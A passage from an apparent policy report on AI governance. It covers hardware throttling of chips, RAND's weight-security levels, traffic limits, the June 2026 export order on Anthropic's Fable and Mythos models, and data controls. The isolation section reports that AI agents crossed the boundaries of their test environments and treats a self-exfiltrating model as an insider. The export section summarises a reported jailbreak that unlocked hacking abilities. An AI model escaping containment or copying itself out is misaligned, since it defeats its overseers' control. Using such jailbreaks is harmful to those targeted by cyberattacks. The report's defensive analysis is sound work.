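In tests of the design on a simulated Nvidia A100 running parts of real language models, cutting the cache to an eighth of its size reduced performance by 80 per cent while the model was reading a prompt, so reading took five times as long. The cut had almost no effect while the model was writing an answer. Making the cache eight times slower substantially slowed writing but barely affected reading. An operator could therefore slow one kind of work with little effect on the other.

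The change took full effect within 80,000 clock cycles, or less than a tenth of a millisecond on an A100. The added circuitry would contain fewer than about 10,000 one-bit storage elements, a negligible number on a modern chip. Slowing the chip's internal network reduced performance even more, by 87 per cent, but Ma and Forzani left that out of the main design because it affects every kind of program.

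Nobody has built such a chip, and the tests covered inference, not training. The design also assumes that no attacker can alter the chip's circuits. It does not specify how anyone would detect dangerous behaviour or who could trigger the throttle.

All three methods create a new security risk, because whoever controls the licences or the trigger can disable other people's computers. Someone who stole the signing key could issue licences to smugglers, and an attacker who blocked renewals could stop chips that hospitals or banks depend on. Throttling limits the damage from a mistake but not from a stolen key.

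By accepting remote disabling, foreign governments would also give Washington the power to shut down their data centres. Ansari considers this political objection more serious than the technical ones. Requiring several governments to approve a shutdown would reduce the risk, but nobody has worked out such a system in detail. Nvidia left an off switch out of Fleet Intelligence partly to avoid suspicions of a back door.

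### How ready is the technology?

Ansari's review covers 20 mechanisms: seven for monitoring, six for verifying what an operator says and seven for enforcement. He rated the most advanced publicly described version of each on a four-point scale adapted from engineering. Some mechanisms appear more than once because they have easier and harder versions. Where sources disagreed, he took the more cautious view. The ratings are one researcher's reading of the literature, not test results.

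| Rating | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud billing records; workload classification with a cooperative operator; power monitoring; trade data | Physical inspection | Cutting off cloud customers; export controls; reporting of large training runs |
| Near-term: needs engineering but no basic research | Workload classification that resists disguise; customer checks; location checks by software; chip registers | Attestation on existing commercial chips | Limits on networks between chips; wider controls on the supply chain |
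| Needs research and development | Tamper-resistant counting of FLOP on the chip | Signed records of a workload; proof of training; a sealed supervising processor; attestation that can resist a state | Off switches; remote disabling; licences enforced by hardware |
| Speculative | None | Training runs that need several parties' signatures | Networking limits built into chips; remote disabling, on political grounds |

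Most mechanisms that work today depend on an honest operator or a person on site. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found the same pattern in a second set of 20 mechanisms, which apply when people use a finished model. Fifteen had a basis in commercial products, but none was adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself.

Ansari argues that hardware protections can deter a company from breaking a rule without being unbreakable, as long as cheating costs more than complying. A state with a specialised laboratory could probably defeat the protections on a single chip, but doing so thousands of times would be impractical and would leave traces that inspectors could find. He worries more about a state that tampers with the design or the factory, because one hidden flaw could affect every chip.

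Time may be a bigger obstacle. Ansari cites an estimate that chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If work had begun when he published in April 2026, the controls would become widespread between late 2031 and 2034.

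## How can a laboratory wall off its model weights?

Laboratories can protect their weights without waiting for new chips. They can keep the weights in a few guarded places, let people use them only through software that doesn't let them copy the file, and limit how much data leaves the building. Together these measures can probably stop criminal gangs and most dishonest employees. They are much less likely to stop a leading intelligence service, and Anthropic itself says no leading developer has the security needed to do that.

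### Five levels of attacker

The usual scale for this protection comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* by RAND (2024), an American research institute. The scale has five levels, each describing the defences a laboratory would need against a different group of attackers. Each level includes everything the levels below it require. The report draws on interviews with more than 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It also lists 38 ways to steal weights, from tricking an employee to a military takeover of the site.

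| Level | Attacker | Some of what the level demands |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Access logs; login with a second factor; encryption of the weights where practical |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; a way to block copies that break the rules, or regular searches for them; tests by outside experts |
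| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | A few central storage sites; restricted interfaces; approval by two people; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage; limits on output built into hardware; encryption during use; four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priority | A completely isolated network, except for models in public use; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers |

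The biggest change from SL2 to SL3 is that SL3 also protects against the company's own staff. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a company at SL2, which has no measures aimed specifically at them. At SL4, RAND wants hardware, not software, to enforce the rules at the most important points, so companies may have to change how they set up their data centres.

An attack that is too hard for an amateur may be easy for a state. In the press release for the report, RAND (2024) gives the example of finding and using a flaw in a company's machine-learning software. At an average technology company with only SL1 protection, an amateur's chance of success might be under 20 per cent, while the most capable state's would be over 80 per cent.

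The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but not on the upper levels. Some thought SL3 was enough to stop anyone, while others said no defence would ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Whether a laboratory has reached SL4 or SL5 is therefore partly a matter of opinion. RAND's estimates also assume that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret, so a company whose own government might try to take the weights would find them harder to protect.

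### From SL3 to SL5

RAND presented the 2024 levels as a guide, not as a standard that an auditor could apply, but it has since written a standard for the third level. *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, sets out 262 controls against 31 attack routes that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND adapted the controls from a US government security catalogue and designed them for companies to introduce in stages over six to twelve months.

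SL5 will take much longer. RAND wrote in 2024 that it was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from AI companies, is trying to make it available by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the group's first draft, covers the parts that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. The group hopes that laboratories that start on these early could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

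The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It also applies two measures from RAND's SL4 benchmark more strictly, encryption during use and hardware limits on output, so a laboratory working towards SL5 would meet part of SL4 on the way.

### Fewer copies and fewer people

A thief needs only the worst-guarded copy of the weights, so at SL3 a company keeps them in a small number of centrally managed places, and researchers cannot make extra copies for convenience. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each new copy, such as one needed to open a data centre.

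RAND also suggests limiting how many people have access. At SL3, 20 people may copy the weights and 50 may work with them directly on an isolated network. Another 100 may run their own programs on the weights, but only on a system that restricts how much data comes out. The experts disagreed sharply about such numbers. Some said weights could not be secure unless at most a few dozen people had access, while others considered such a limit unnecessary or unworkable.

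Two people must approve changes to the code that guards the weights. This stops a single employee who has been bribed or threatened, or an outsider who has taken over one employee's account. Two employees working together could still approve a harmful change. The rule is also useless if the system has an emergency override, so RAND wants companies to remove every way around the rule. The SL5 draft applies the same idea to rooms, where even staff with the highest clearance work in pairs.

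For a public service, keeping "few copies" of the weights can only mean keeping them in few places, because serving many users takes many copies. A company running a trillion-parameter model on 100,000 H100s, with two eight-chip servers per copy, would have about 6,250 copies in memory at once.

### Interfaces that return answers

Most people who use a model don't need a copy of its weights. Customers send and receive text without access to the weights, and RAND recommends similar restrictions for the developer's own staff. Researchers who want to train a finished model further could use two interfaces that don't return the weights. One would run the model on their inputs and return the results from its final layer. The other would pass the corrections from training back through the model.

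The company's security team would have to review each interface, because one that never returns the whole weight file might still reveal too much of it over many requests. Interfaces also cannot stop a customer from training another model on the model's answers, a separate problem called distillation.

These restrictions would hinder some safety research. Many popular tools for debugging models or studying their internals require full access to the weights. RAND would let researchers use such tools in a room with an isolated network, where nobody may bring in or take out electronic devices. That is safer, but it costs more and is hard to provide for a large team.

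### Isolation and encryption

An isolated network has no connection to the internet, so an intruder cannot reach it from abroad. The lack of a connection also meant that OpenAI had to send its weights to Los Alamos by courier. Someone inside the building could still carry the weights out, so RAND's version of an isolated network also disables USB ports and Bluetooth.

The SL5 draft puts one compartment inside another. Researchers would work on an outer network with no outside connections. It could link several sites, but only over lines protected by two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one would not expose the traffic. This network would contain "weight enclaves", which would hold the weights and the machines that need direct access to them. An enclave would run only code that the company had tested and signed. Each would occupy a single site, with no direct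 network link to any other enclave.

Isolation also helps contain the models themselves. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that AI agents from several leading companies crossed the boundaries of their own test environments during 2026. Thiergart and colleagues count a model that tries to copy itself out of the laboratory as a kind of insider. They expect most defences against state attackers to work against such a model too, but leave measures aimed specifically at it to later versions of their work.

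Confidential computing protects weights while they are in use, which ordinary encryption does not. It keeps the decrypted weights inside a protected area that the server's other software cannot read. A dishonest administrator at a cloud company, or an intruder who had taken over the server, would see only encrypted data. This matters to OpenAI and Anthropic because they run their models mostly on other companies' hardware.

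The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, although it was not ready for everyday use in mid-2024. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in March 2026. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the server's main processor for part of the protection, and chipmakers do not design commercial versions to withstand physical attack. New hardware features take years to develop, so laboratories need to ask for them while chipmakers are still designing the chips.

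Confidential computing is easier to use for protecting a developer's own weights than for government monitoring of chips, because the developer wants it to work and can choose a cloud company that will cooperate. A regulator needs it to work even against an operator who may want to cheat.

### What a traffic limit buys

If the other barriers fail, a limit on outgoing traffic can still slow a theft. Sending a 1-terabyte model takes about two hours on an unrestricted 1-gigabit line, about nine days at 10 megabits per second, and about three months at 1 megabit per second. The delay gives the security team more time to notice the transfer and cut the connection. If the limit is built into the hardware, an intruder who controls the software cannot raise it.

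However, a thief may not need the whole terabyte. Models often work fairly well in compressed form, and even part of one might be dangerous. RAND therefore advises companies to plan as if the useful part were a tenth of the file or less.

| Limit on outgoing traffic | Time to send 1 terabyte | Time to send 100 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 22 hours |
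| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 9 days |
| 400 kilobytes per hour | 285 years | 29 years |

With RAND's safety margin and a limit of 10 megabits per second, the security team would have less than a day to stop a transfer of the weights, so a transfer that began on Saturday morning would finish before anyone came to work on Monday.

The last row is RAND's own example of a limit for a server on which staff may run any program. It allows about 67,000 words an hour, far more than anyone can read. A researcher who only wants to see results would hardly notice the limit, but it would severely hamper one who needs to export large amounts of data.

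RAND also suggests allowing up to 50 researchers to take out 1 gigabyte each per month. One researcher alone would need more than eight years to take out 100 gigabytes. All 50 together would need two months, so the number of accounts matters as much as the size of each allowance.

The experts disagreed sharply about traffic limits. Some thought the limits would be extremely useful and cause little inconvenience, while others expected them to do little except obstruct legitimate work. Which view is right depends largely on how much data has to leave the system in normal use.

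### Serving millions of users

A limit of 1 megabit per second would let a chatbot send about 1.8 million 1,000-word answers a day, at about 6 kilobytes each. A popular service that sent a billion such answers a day would put out 6 terabytes, six times the size of the model. Thiergart and colleagues say that their limit works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and that otherwise a company needs different controls.

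A laboratory could get around this problem by limiting the outgoing data rate of each copy of the model separately. If 6,250 copies shared those billion answers, each would send out about 1 gigabyte a day, or an average of 0.09 megabits per second. A limit of 1 megabit per second on each copy would leave plenty of room for busy periods, and stealing the full terabyte from any one copy would again take about three months. This would not help much against an intruder who controlled hundreds of servers, and a service that produced video would need far higher limits.

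A public service is hard to isolate partly because it has to accept requests from the internet. In 2024, RAND did not believe that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could defend any internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Its SL5 benchmark therefore exempts models in public use from full isolation and calls for research into specialised hardware that could protect them.

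The SL5 draft mostly avoids the conflict by assuming that a laboratory uses its best model for AI research inside the company, where the model may be worth more than it would earn from customers. The laboratory could keep that model in an enclave and sell access to a weaker one. But many companies fund their research by selling access to their best models, and this arrangement would also make the public wait longer for each advance.

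Isolation would also make it harder to train a model across several sites. Copies of the model at different sites have to exchange updates, and sending a terabyte of updates at 1 megabit per second would take three months. Under the SL5 draft, couriers would have to carry the updates on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some kinds of training might work with one exchange a day, but they call this speculative and accept that training across sites may not be feasible.

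### Where the laboratories stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. It cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, said on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". The Israeli news site ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* adds that there is no evidence that Chinese hackers have stolen either company's models.

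The rating is plausible because Anthropic had already admitted most of it. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) reports that the company's August risk report described its security as insufficient against sophisticated insiders and advanced state hackers. SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, so the admission also suggests that Anthropic is slightly below SL3. According to Protothema, a Greek news site, OpenAI told reporters that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

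In 2024 RAND recommended that laboratories start with several measures it thought feasible within a year, including fewer copies of the weights, fewer authorised people and hardened interfaces. If the December rating is right, the two companies have taken more than two years to get close to SL3.

Anthropic has recently moved faster. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default and began moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April.

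Anthropic took further steps in the autumn. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, it has built highly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. It is also replacing outside suppliers' software with its own, which reduces the number of companies whose mistakes could expose the weights. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that developers need to slow down enough to build AI safely.

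Anthropic also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were or how many remain. Amodei said the number was typical of what AI tools were finding across the industry, so other laboratories probably have a similar backlog.

Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to make time for this work and for safety research. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision.

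The training delay is separate from Anthropic's recent pause on releasing new frontier models to the public. The company paused releases because its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, were not good enough for more capable models. Better filters would not prevent someone from stealing a model's weights.

### The cost to research

Amodei calls a six-week delay substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. He puts the American lead over Chinese models at six to twelve months, so the delay uses up between an eighth and a quarter of it. But a stolen model could wipe out the whole lead, at least for that generation. On those figures, the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of such a theft by about a quarter, assuming Chinese developers do not slow down too.

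A one-off delay is easier to accept than permanent restrictions. At SL3, staff cannot take a sensitive action until the security team has reviewed it. At SL5, they cannot connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix an urgent fault. RAND's experts disagreed most about measures like these, which would reduce productivity and change how people work together.

Each company also pays for its own security, and a competitor that spends less can release its next model sooner. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that laboratories "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Amodei also wants legislation, because one careless company could put the public at risk even if the others were careful.

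Some measures require a government to help laboratories as well as pressure them. Laboratories can check an employee's history and interview references, but they cannot grant a security clearance. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be enough for SL5. Rosen argues that laboratories also need access to classified assessments of who is trying to attack them.

### Ideas in people's heads

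A laboratory's training methods are much harder to wall off than its weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extend RAND's approach to these methods and list 44 ways the methods could leak. A method may be spread across code, documents, chat messages and the memories of everyone who has worked on it, so there is no single file to guard. Some methods can be passed on in a few lines of code or a short conversation.

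Traffic limits can't stop someone from leaking a training method. At 1 megabit per second, a terabyte of weights takes three months to send, but a 1,000-word description of a method takes a twentieth of a second. Interfaces don't help much either, because researchers have to understand a method to improve it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalizing what staff know. A company would divide its methods into areas, let staff see only what they need for their work, and limit how many people know a complete method. They propose five levels of protection, matched to the same five groups of attackers. The first two consist mostly of good ordinary security. The third adds formal secrecy classifications and separate networks for different areas. At the top two, a laboratory might need isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and restrictions on remote work, travel and whom staff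 may talk to.

These restrictions could slow research more than any barrier around the weights would. A researcher who knows only one part of a training method cannot give away the rest, but is also less likely to notice how two parts could work better together. Strict secrecy may also drive people to competitors, and they would take what they know with them. Anthropic plans to protect its methods by moving more of its research into restricted environments. This should help against hackers but not against an employee who leaves.

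However, stolen methods are less immediately useful than stolen weights, because whoever learns them still has to gather the data and find thousands of chips to train on. Export controls make it harder for a Chinese developer to get those chips, though this matters less if the stolen method reduces the number needed.

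## Can a government put a model itself under export control?

An export control on a model limits where its owner may send it or whom the owner may let use it, whereas a laboratory's own security protects the weights from theft. The United States has tried such controls twice. It issued a rule on model weights in January 2025 but never enforced it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from using two of its models. That order took effect within hours and lasted 18 days, and the first lawsuit against it ended before a court had decided whether it was legal.

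### The 2025 control on weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, capped chip exports and also created a classification for model weights, numbered 4E091. It applied to the weights of any unpublished model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP or more. That total included later training of a finished model, but not the computing used to collect training data. The threshold is ten times the one in the European Union's AI Act. To reach it in 90 days, a developer would need about 32,500 H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed.

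BIS chose that figure partly because a lower one would have achieved little, since companies already stored smaller models worldwide and foreign developers offered similar ones. Officials expected models above the threshold to make it much easier to build weapons or attack computer networks. They treated training compute as a reasonable proxy for ability and said they would consider better measures if any appeared.

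The rule required a licence to send such weights to any country. BIS applied a presumption of denial for most destinations, because a single leak could give a terrorist group permanent access to the model's full abilities. But a licence exception let companies based in the United States or 18 allied countries hold the weights in most of the world if they met certain security conditions. BIS accepted that American developers might need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well.

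The control also covered models trained abroad on chips made with American technology. A Brazilian company that trained a large enough model on Nvidia hardware could have needed a US licence to send the weights to another country.

BIS chose not to restrict online access. People abroad could keep using the most advanced models through an app or API, because the weights would stay where they were. Foreign employees of American and allied companies could also work with the weights without a deemed-export licence.

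Published weights were exempt too. BIS knew of no published model above the threshold, and it judged the best published models weaker than the best closed ones. It also thought that, for the time being, the benefits of letting anyone download a model outweighed the risks. Small research groups could study the model's safety, and small companies could build products such as translation tools.

The exemption also covered any closed model less capable than the best open one, since nobody would have reason to steal weights when they could download better ones. Each strong open release would therefore have exempted more closed models. A developer could also exempt its own model by publishing the weights, which would spread them far more widely than any licensed export. BIS said only that the government would monitor the risks from open models and consider a response if those risks grew.

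Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule on rented chips formally removed 4E091 from the regulations. The rule also removed the provision covering weights trained abroad, according to Holland & Knight.

### Eighteen days in June

The second attempt restricted the use of a model, wherever its weights were. In the second week of June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos has certain safeguards lifted, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anyone could use Fable. Anthropic restricted Mythos to partners in its Glasswing programme, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

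On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report. Ten days earlier, an executive order had set up a voluntary process for developers and the government to work together on releasing frontier models.

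Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter containing the directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. It covered foreigners inside the United States as well as those abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at such short notice, so it switched off both models for every customer. Its other models stayed available.

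The reported trigger was a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do something its safeguards are meant to prevent. News Anyway's *Legion Lawsuit Over Anthropic Models Tests US Export Control Power* (2026) traces the story to the Wall Street Journal and Semafor. They reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials that Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 had obtained information that could help in cyberattacks. Another report pointed to Britain's AI Security Institute. Four days before the order, the head of its red team, which attacks models to test them, had announced "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

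Accounts of what the American researchers achieved differ a good deal. Mayer Brown, relying on public reporting, says their method unlocked the model's unrestricted hacking abilities, such as finding unknown software flaws and writing working code to exploit them. Anthropic said the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor flaws, all already known. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find such flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix what was wrong with it.

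However, Anthropic was partly guessing, because the government had described its evidence only verbally. The company assumed that the order was based on a report it had seen.

Anthropic also objected to the standard the government seemed to be applying. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were reason enough to recall a model, no frontier developer could release a new one. Before the launch, the company, the US and British governments and outside testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak. But Anthropic suspects that no developer can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak, so it tries to make jailbreaks either narrow or very hard to find. It also keeps customers' data for 30 days to detect and stop attacks.

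On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, under which Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He wrote that the department had evaluated the risk of diversion and that appropriate safeguards were in place. The exemption also covered foreign employees of Anthropic and of the listed organisations. Fortune (2026) quotes Lutnick as calling the recipients "certain trusted partners", and Anthropic described them as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

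The second letter did not restore access to Fable 5, the version built for the public. The version with fewer safeguards came back first because it had a small number of known users.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in much the same way on the same day. Mayer Brown, which does not name the company, reports that the company had shown the models to the government in advance. At the government's request, the company then released them only to a "small group of trusted partners" and had told officials about their participation. The company called this a short-term step and expected a wider release within weeks.

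The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June.

### The legal grounds

The June order cited two provisions. Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets BIS notify a company that it needs a licence for particular exports when there is an unacceptable risk that those exports will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

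Lawyers call such a notice an "is informed" letter. The government does not publish these letters. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the department has sent them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often before issuing a public rule. The letter to Anthropic was far broader, because it covered every foreigner in the world.

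That breadth is hard to justify under section 744.22. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for requiring a licence for all foreigners on that basis, whatever their country or purpose. The government could argue that only a worldwide rule would catch a Chinese agency hiding behind an account in Canada or Singapore. But the agency could equally use an American front company, and the order did not restrict Americans.

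It is also unclear whether the regulations cover models. The regulations apply to technology, which the 2018 statute defines as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. The letter did not say which item Fable or Mythos was necessary for. The regulations' own definition of technology includes the word "models", but Mayer Brown points out that this wording dates from 1996 or earlier, before models of this kind existed.

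Even if a model counts as technology, BIS had to treat answering a question online as releasing it. BIS had told companies the opposite in its opinions on cloud computing, and Congress was still considering a bill to give the agency power over remote access. If BIS already has this power, it could apply that power to many other online products, especially security tools that find flaws in software.

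On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the steps required by Section 4817, which include consulting other agencies and giving public notice. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), released by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, they also asked whether other public models had the same abilities and whether the department had tested them all against the same standard.

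According to Just Security, some observers suspected that the government had singled out Anthropic because the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk in February. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* reports that their dispute arose when Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

Anthropic did not challenge the June order in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company, makes software that helps lawyers draft court documents. It had been using Fable 5 to build its product, and some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. Legion sued the government on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports. It asked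 the court to set the order aside and said it would seek a preliminary injunction to block enforcement during the case. Legion called the harm "existential", arguing that AI was advancing so fast that it could never regain ground lost to competitors during a suspension.

Sawicki (2026), in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, reported on 7 July that Legion had withdrawn its claims. *Legion LegalTech v. United States* therefore settled none of the legal questions. Another case could easily end the same way, because a developer that wants its product back has more reason to negotiate with the Commerce Department than to sue it, and an order that lasts less than three weeks may end before a judge can rule on it.

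A government could control models more predictably than this. Anthropic itself says the state should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law and based on technical facts. Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, an existing BIS category for items that do not yet have a permanent classification. If BIS published the technical features that make a model a concern, developers could check their models before launch. BIS has since moved in the other direction. The November rule deleted the only classification written for model weights. WilmerHale notes that the rule also gave BIS a new way to impose licence requirements on individual companies by notice, this time for advanced chips.

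### One model, two levels of access

Tiered access is an alternative to switching a model off. The developer offers the same underlying model to the public with strong safeguards and to vetted organisations with fewer safeguards. Fable and Mythos worked this way from the start. The provider answers some requests from vetted organisations that it would refuse from an anonymous user, such as a power company's security team asking for help finding holes in its own network.

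Anonymous users pay for this arrangement with refusals. Anthropic said many people had complained that Fable's safeguards blocked too much.

For the less restricted tier, the companies and the government used lists of names. Anthropic began with its Glasswing partners, the Commerce Department then approved the organisations in its annex, and OpenAI told officials who its early users were. The criteria for getting on a list were much less clear. Lutnick's second letter mentioned diversion risks and safeguards, and Anthropic's description of the recipients gives only their country and line of work. The four House members had asked what criteria would decide whether access would be restored, and who in the administration would apply them.

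A list of American infrastructure operators leaves out many people with good reasons to use the model. A German electricity company does not qualify, however good its security is. Axios reports that losing access to the models had already weakened the cyber defences of American allies. Legion makes software for lawyers, so the second letter did not help it. An independent researcher who looks for flaws in widely used programs has no organisation to put on the list.

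### Nationality, organisation or purpose

The first June letter distinguished between users by nationality, which an AI company has little way of knowing. An IP address shows roughly where a user is, but not whether someone in California is Canadian or someone in Paris is American. Checking passports might not have been enough either, since US deemed-export rules treat permanent residents like citizens.

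This is harder with business customers, because when a company builds a model into its own software, the AI provider can see the company's account but not which employee made each request. Greenberg Traurig advised customers to trace every internal tool, automated agent and sales platform that might pass a request to a restricted model, and to check whether any foreign employee or contractor could use it. Some of that software switches to the newest model automatically, so a company could break the rule unintentionally.

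With more time, Anthropic could have asked users to prove their nationality, but nationality is a poor indicator of who is dangerous. The check would have admitted an American criminal and excluded a Canadian who writes software for lawyers, as well as the foreign engineers who work on Anthropic's safeguards.

Sorting by organisation is much easier. A provider can investigate a few hundred companies, sign contracts with them and make them responsible for what their staff do. The government adopted this approach within two weeks, when it exempted the foreign employees of the organisations on its list. BIS had similarly exempted the foreign staff of American and allied companies in the 2025 rule. But a listed organisation can still have a dishonest employee or lose a password to a hacker, and nobody could investigate each of the hundreds of millions of people to whom Anthropic says it had deployed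 Fable.

The government's actual concern is purpose, and section 744.22 is written in terms of it. For the public version of a model, a provider can judge purpose only from what a user asks and how the account is used over time. This works fairly well when the request itself is suspicious, such as one for code to break into a named company's network, but badly for requests to read code and fix its flaws, the kind that, by Anthropic's account, led to the June order. Programmers make such requests every day, and the provider usually cannot tell whether the code belongs to the person asking.

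## Can training data be fenced off?

Most training data cannot be fenced off because it is already public. Controls are more likely to work for narrow datasets that are new, unpublished and expensive to recreate, such as laboratory measurements of how mutations change a virus. Data controls matter most in biology, where useful models are so small that controls on chips hardly affect them.

### Why general text is hard to withhold

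For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), mostly from a public collection of web text. At roughly four bytes per token, the text comes to about 2.2 terabytes and would take five hours to download at 1 gigabit per second. The engineers who flew to Malaysia carried 36 times as much data in their suitcases.

General text is also easy to replace. When the researchers removed more than 8 per cent of the training documents and reused some of the rest in their place, they saw no loss in the model's general ability. Withholding any single source is therefore unlikely to hold a developer back much.

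### Where data is scarce

Biological measurements are scarcer because someone has to run experiments to get them. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), an essay on a report by the US National Academies, notes that good datasets are rare outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures. Health and genetic records are scarce because they come from particular patients, and hospitals and research programmes already restrict access to protect privacy.

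An AI laboratory's own training material includes human ratings, worked solutions by experts and records of how people use its products. The laboratory can guard this material much as it guards its weights, but a limit on outgoing traffic protects large datasets better than small ones. At 1 megabit per second, an 80-terabyte collection would take 20 years to send out, while 100,000 expert answers of 1,000 words each would take 80 minutes. A competitor can also pay experts to write similar answers, or train on the outputs of the laboratory's model.

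### The bulk-data rule

The Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to US Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), a rule that took effect in April 2025, restricts deals that give China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela access to large collections of Americans' personal data. The department's guide for companies, *Data Security Program* (2025), calls the restrictions "effectively export controls".

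The department's National Security Division enforces the rule, but the company holding the data does most of the checking. It has to know what data it holds and who is asking for it. A foreign organisation that wants to buy the data fails the check if it has its headquarters in one of the six countries, or if that country or its companies own at least half of it. A foreign individual fails if they live in one of those countries or work for such an organisation.

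The rule applies once a collection reaches a certain size. Columbia University's *DOJ Data Security Program* puts the lowest threshold at 100 Americans, for genomic data, and the threshold for other molecular data, such as records of a person's proteins, at 1,000. Above the threshold, companies may not sell the data to anyone who fails the test. For genomic and other molecular data, they also may not give access through a job, a supply contract or an investment.

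The rule applies even if the data is encrypted or anonymised. This makes it stricter than the export regulations on technology, which exempt properly encrypted transfers. An American company selling data to a German one must also include a ban on resale to the six countries in the contract, and report any suspected breach of that ban within 14 days.

JD Supra's *DOJ Issues Data Security Program Requirements (Part I of II)* puts the civil penalty for breaking the rule at up to $377,700 or twice the value of the deal. Deliberate violations can bring a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison. Private lawyers have started using the rule too. Mayer Brown's *Cross-Border Transfers Of American Personal Information Carry Heightened Regulatory, Litigation Risks* (2026) describes class actions arguing that users cannot legally consent to data sharing that breaks it.

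The Justice Department wrote the rule mainly to prevent spying, blackmail and surveillance. The rule may keep American genomes from a Chinese developer, but it does little about biological weapons because its ban on sharing molecular data covers only human data, not pathogen data. It also does not stop an American from misusing data at home.

### Research repositories

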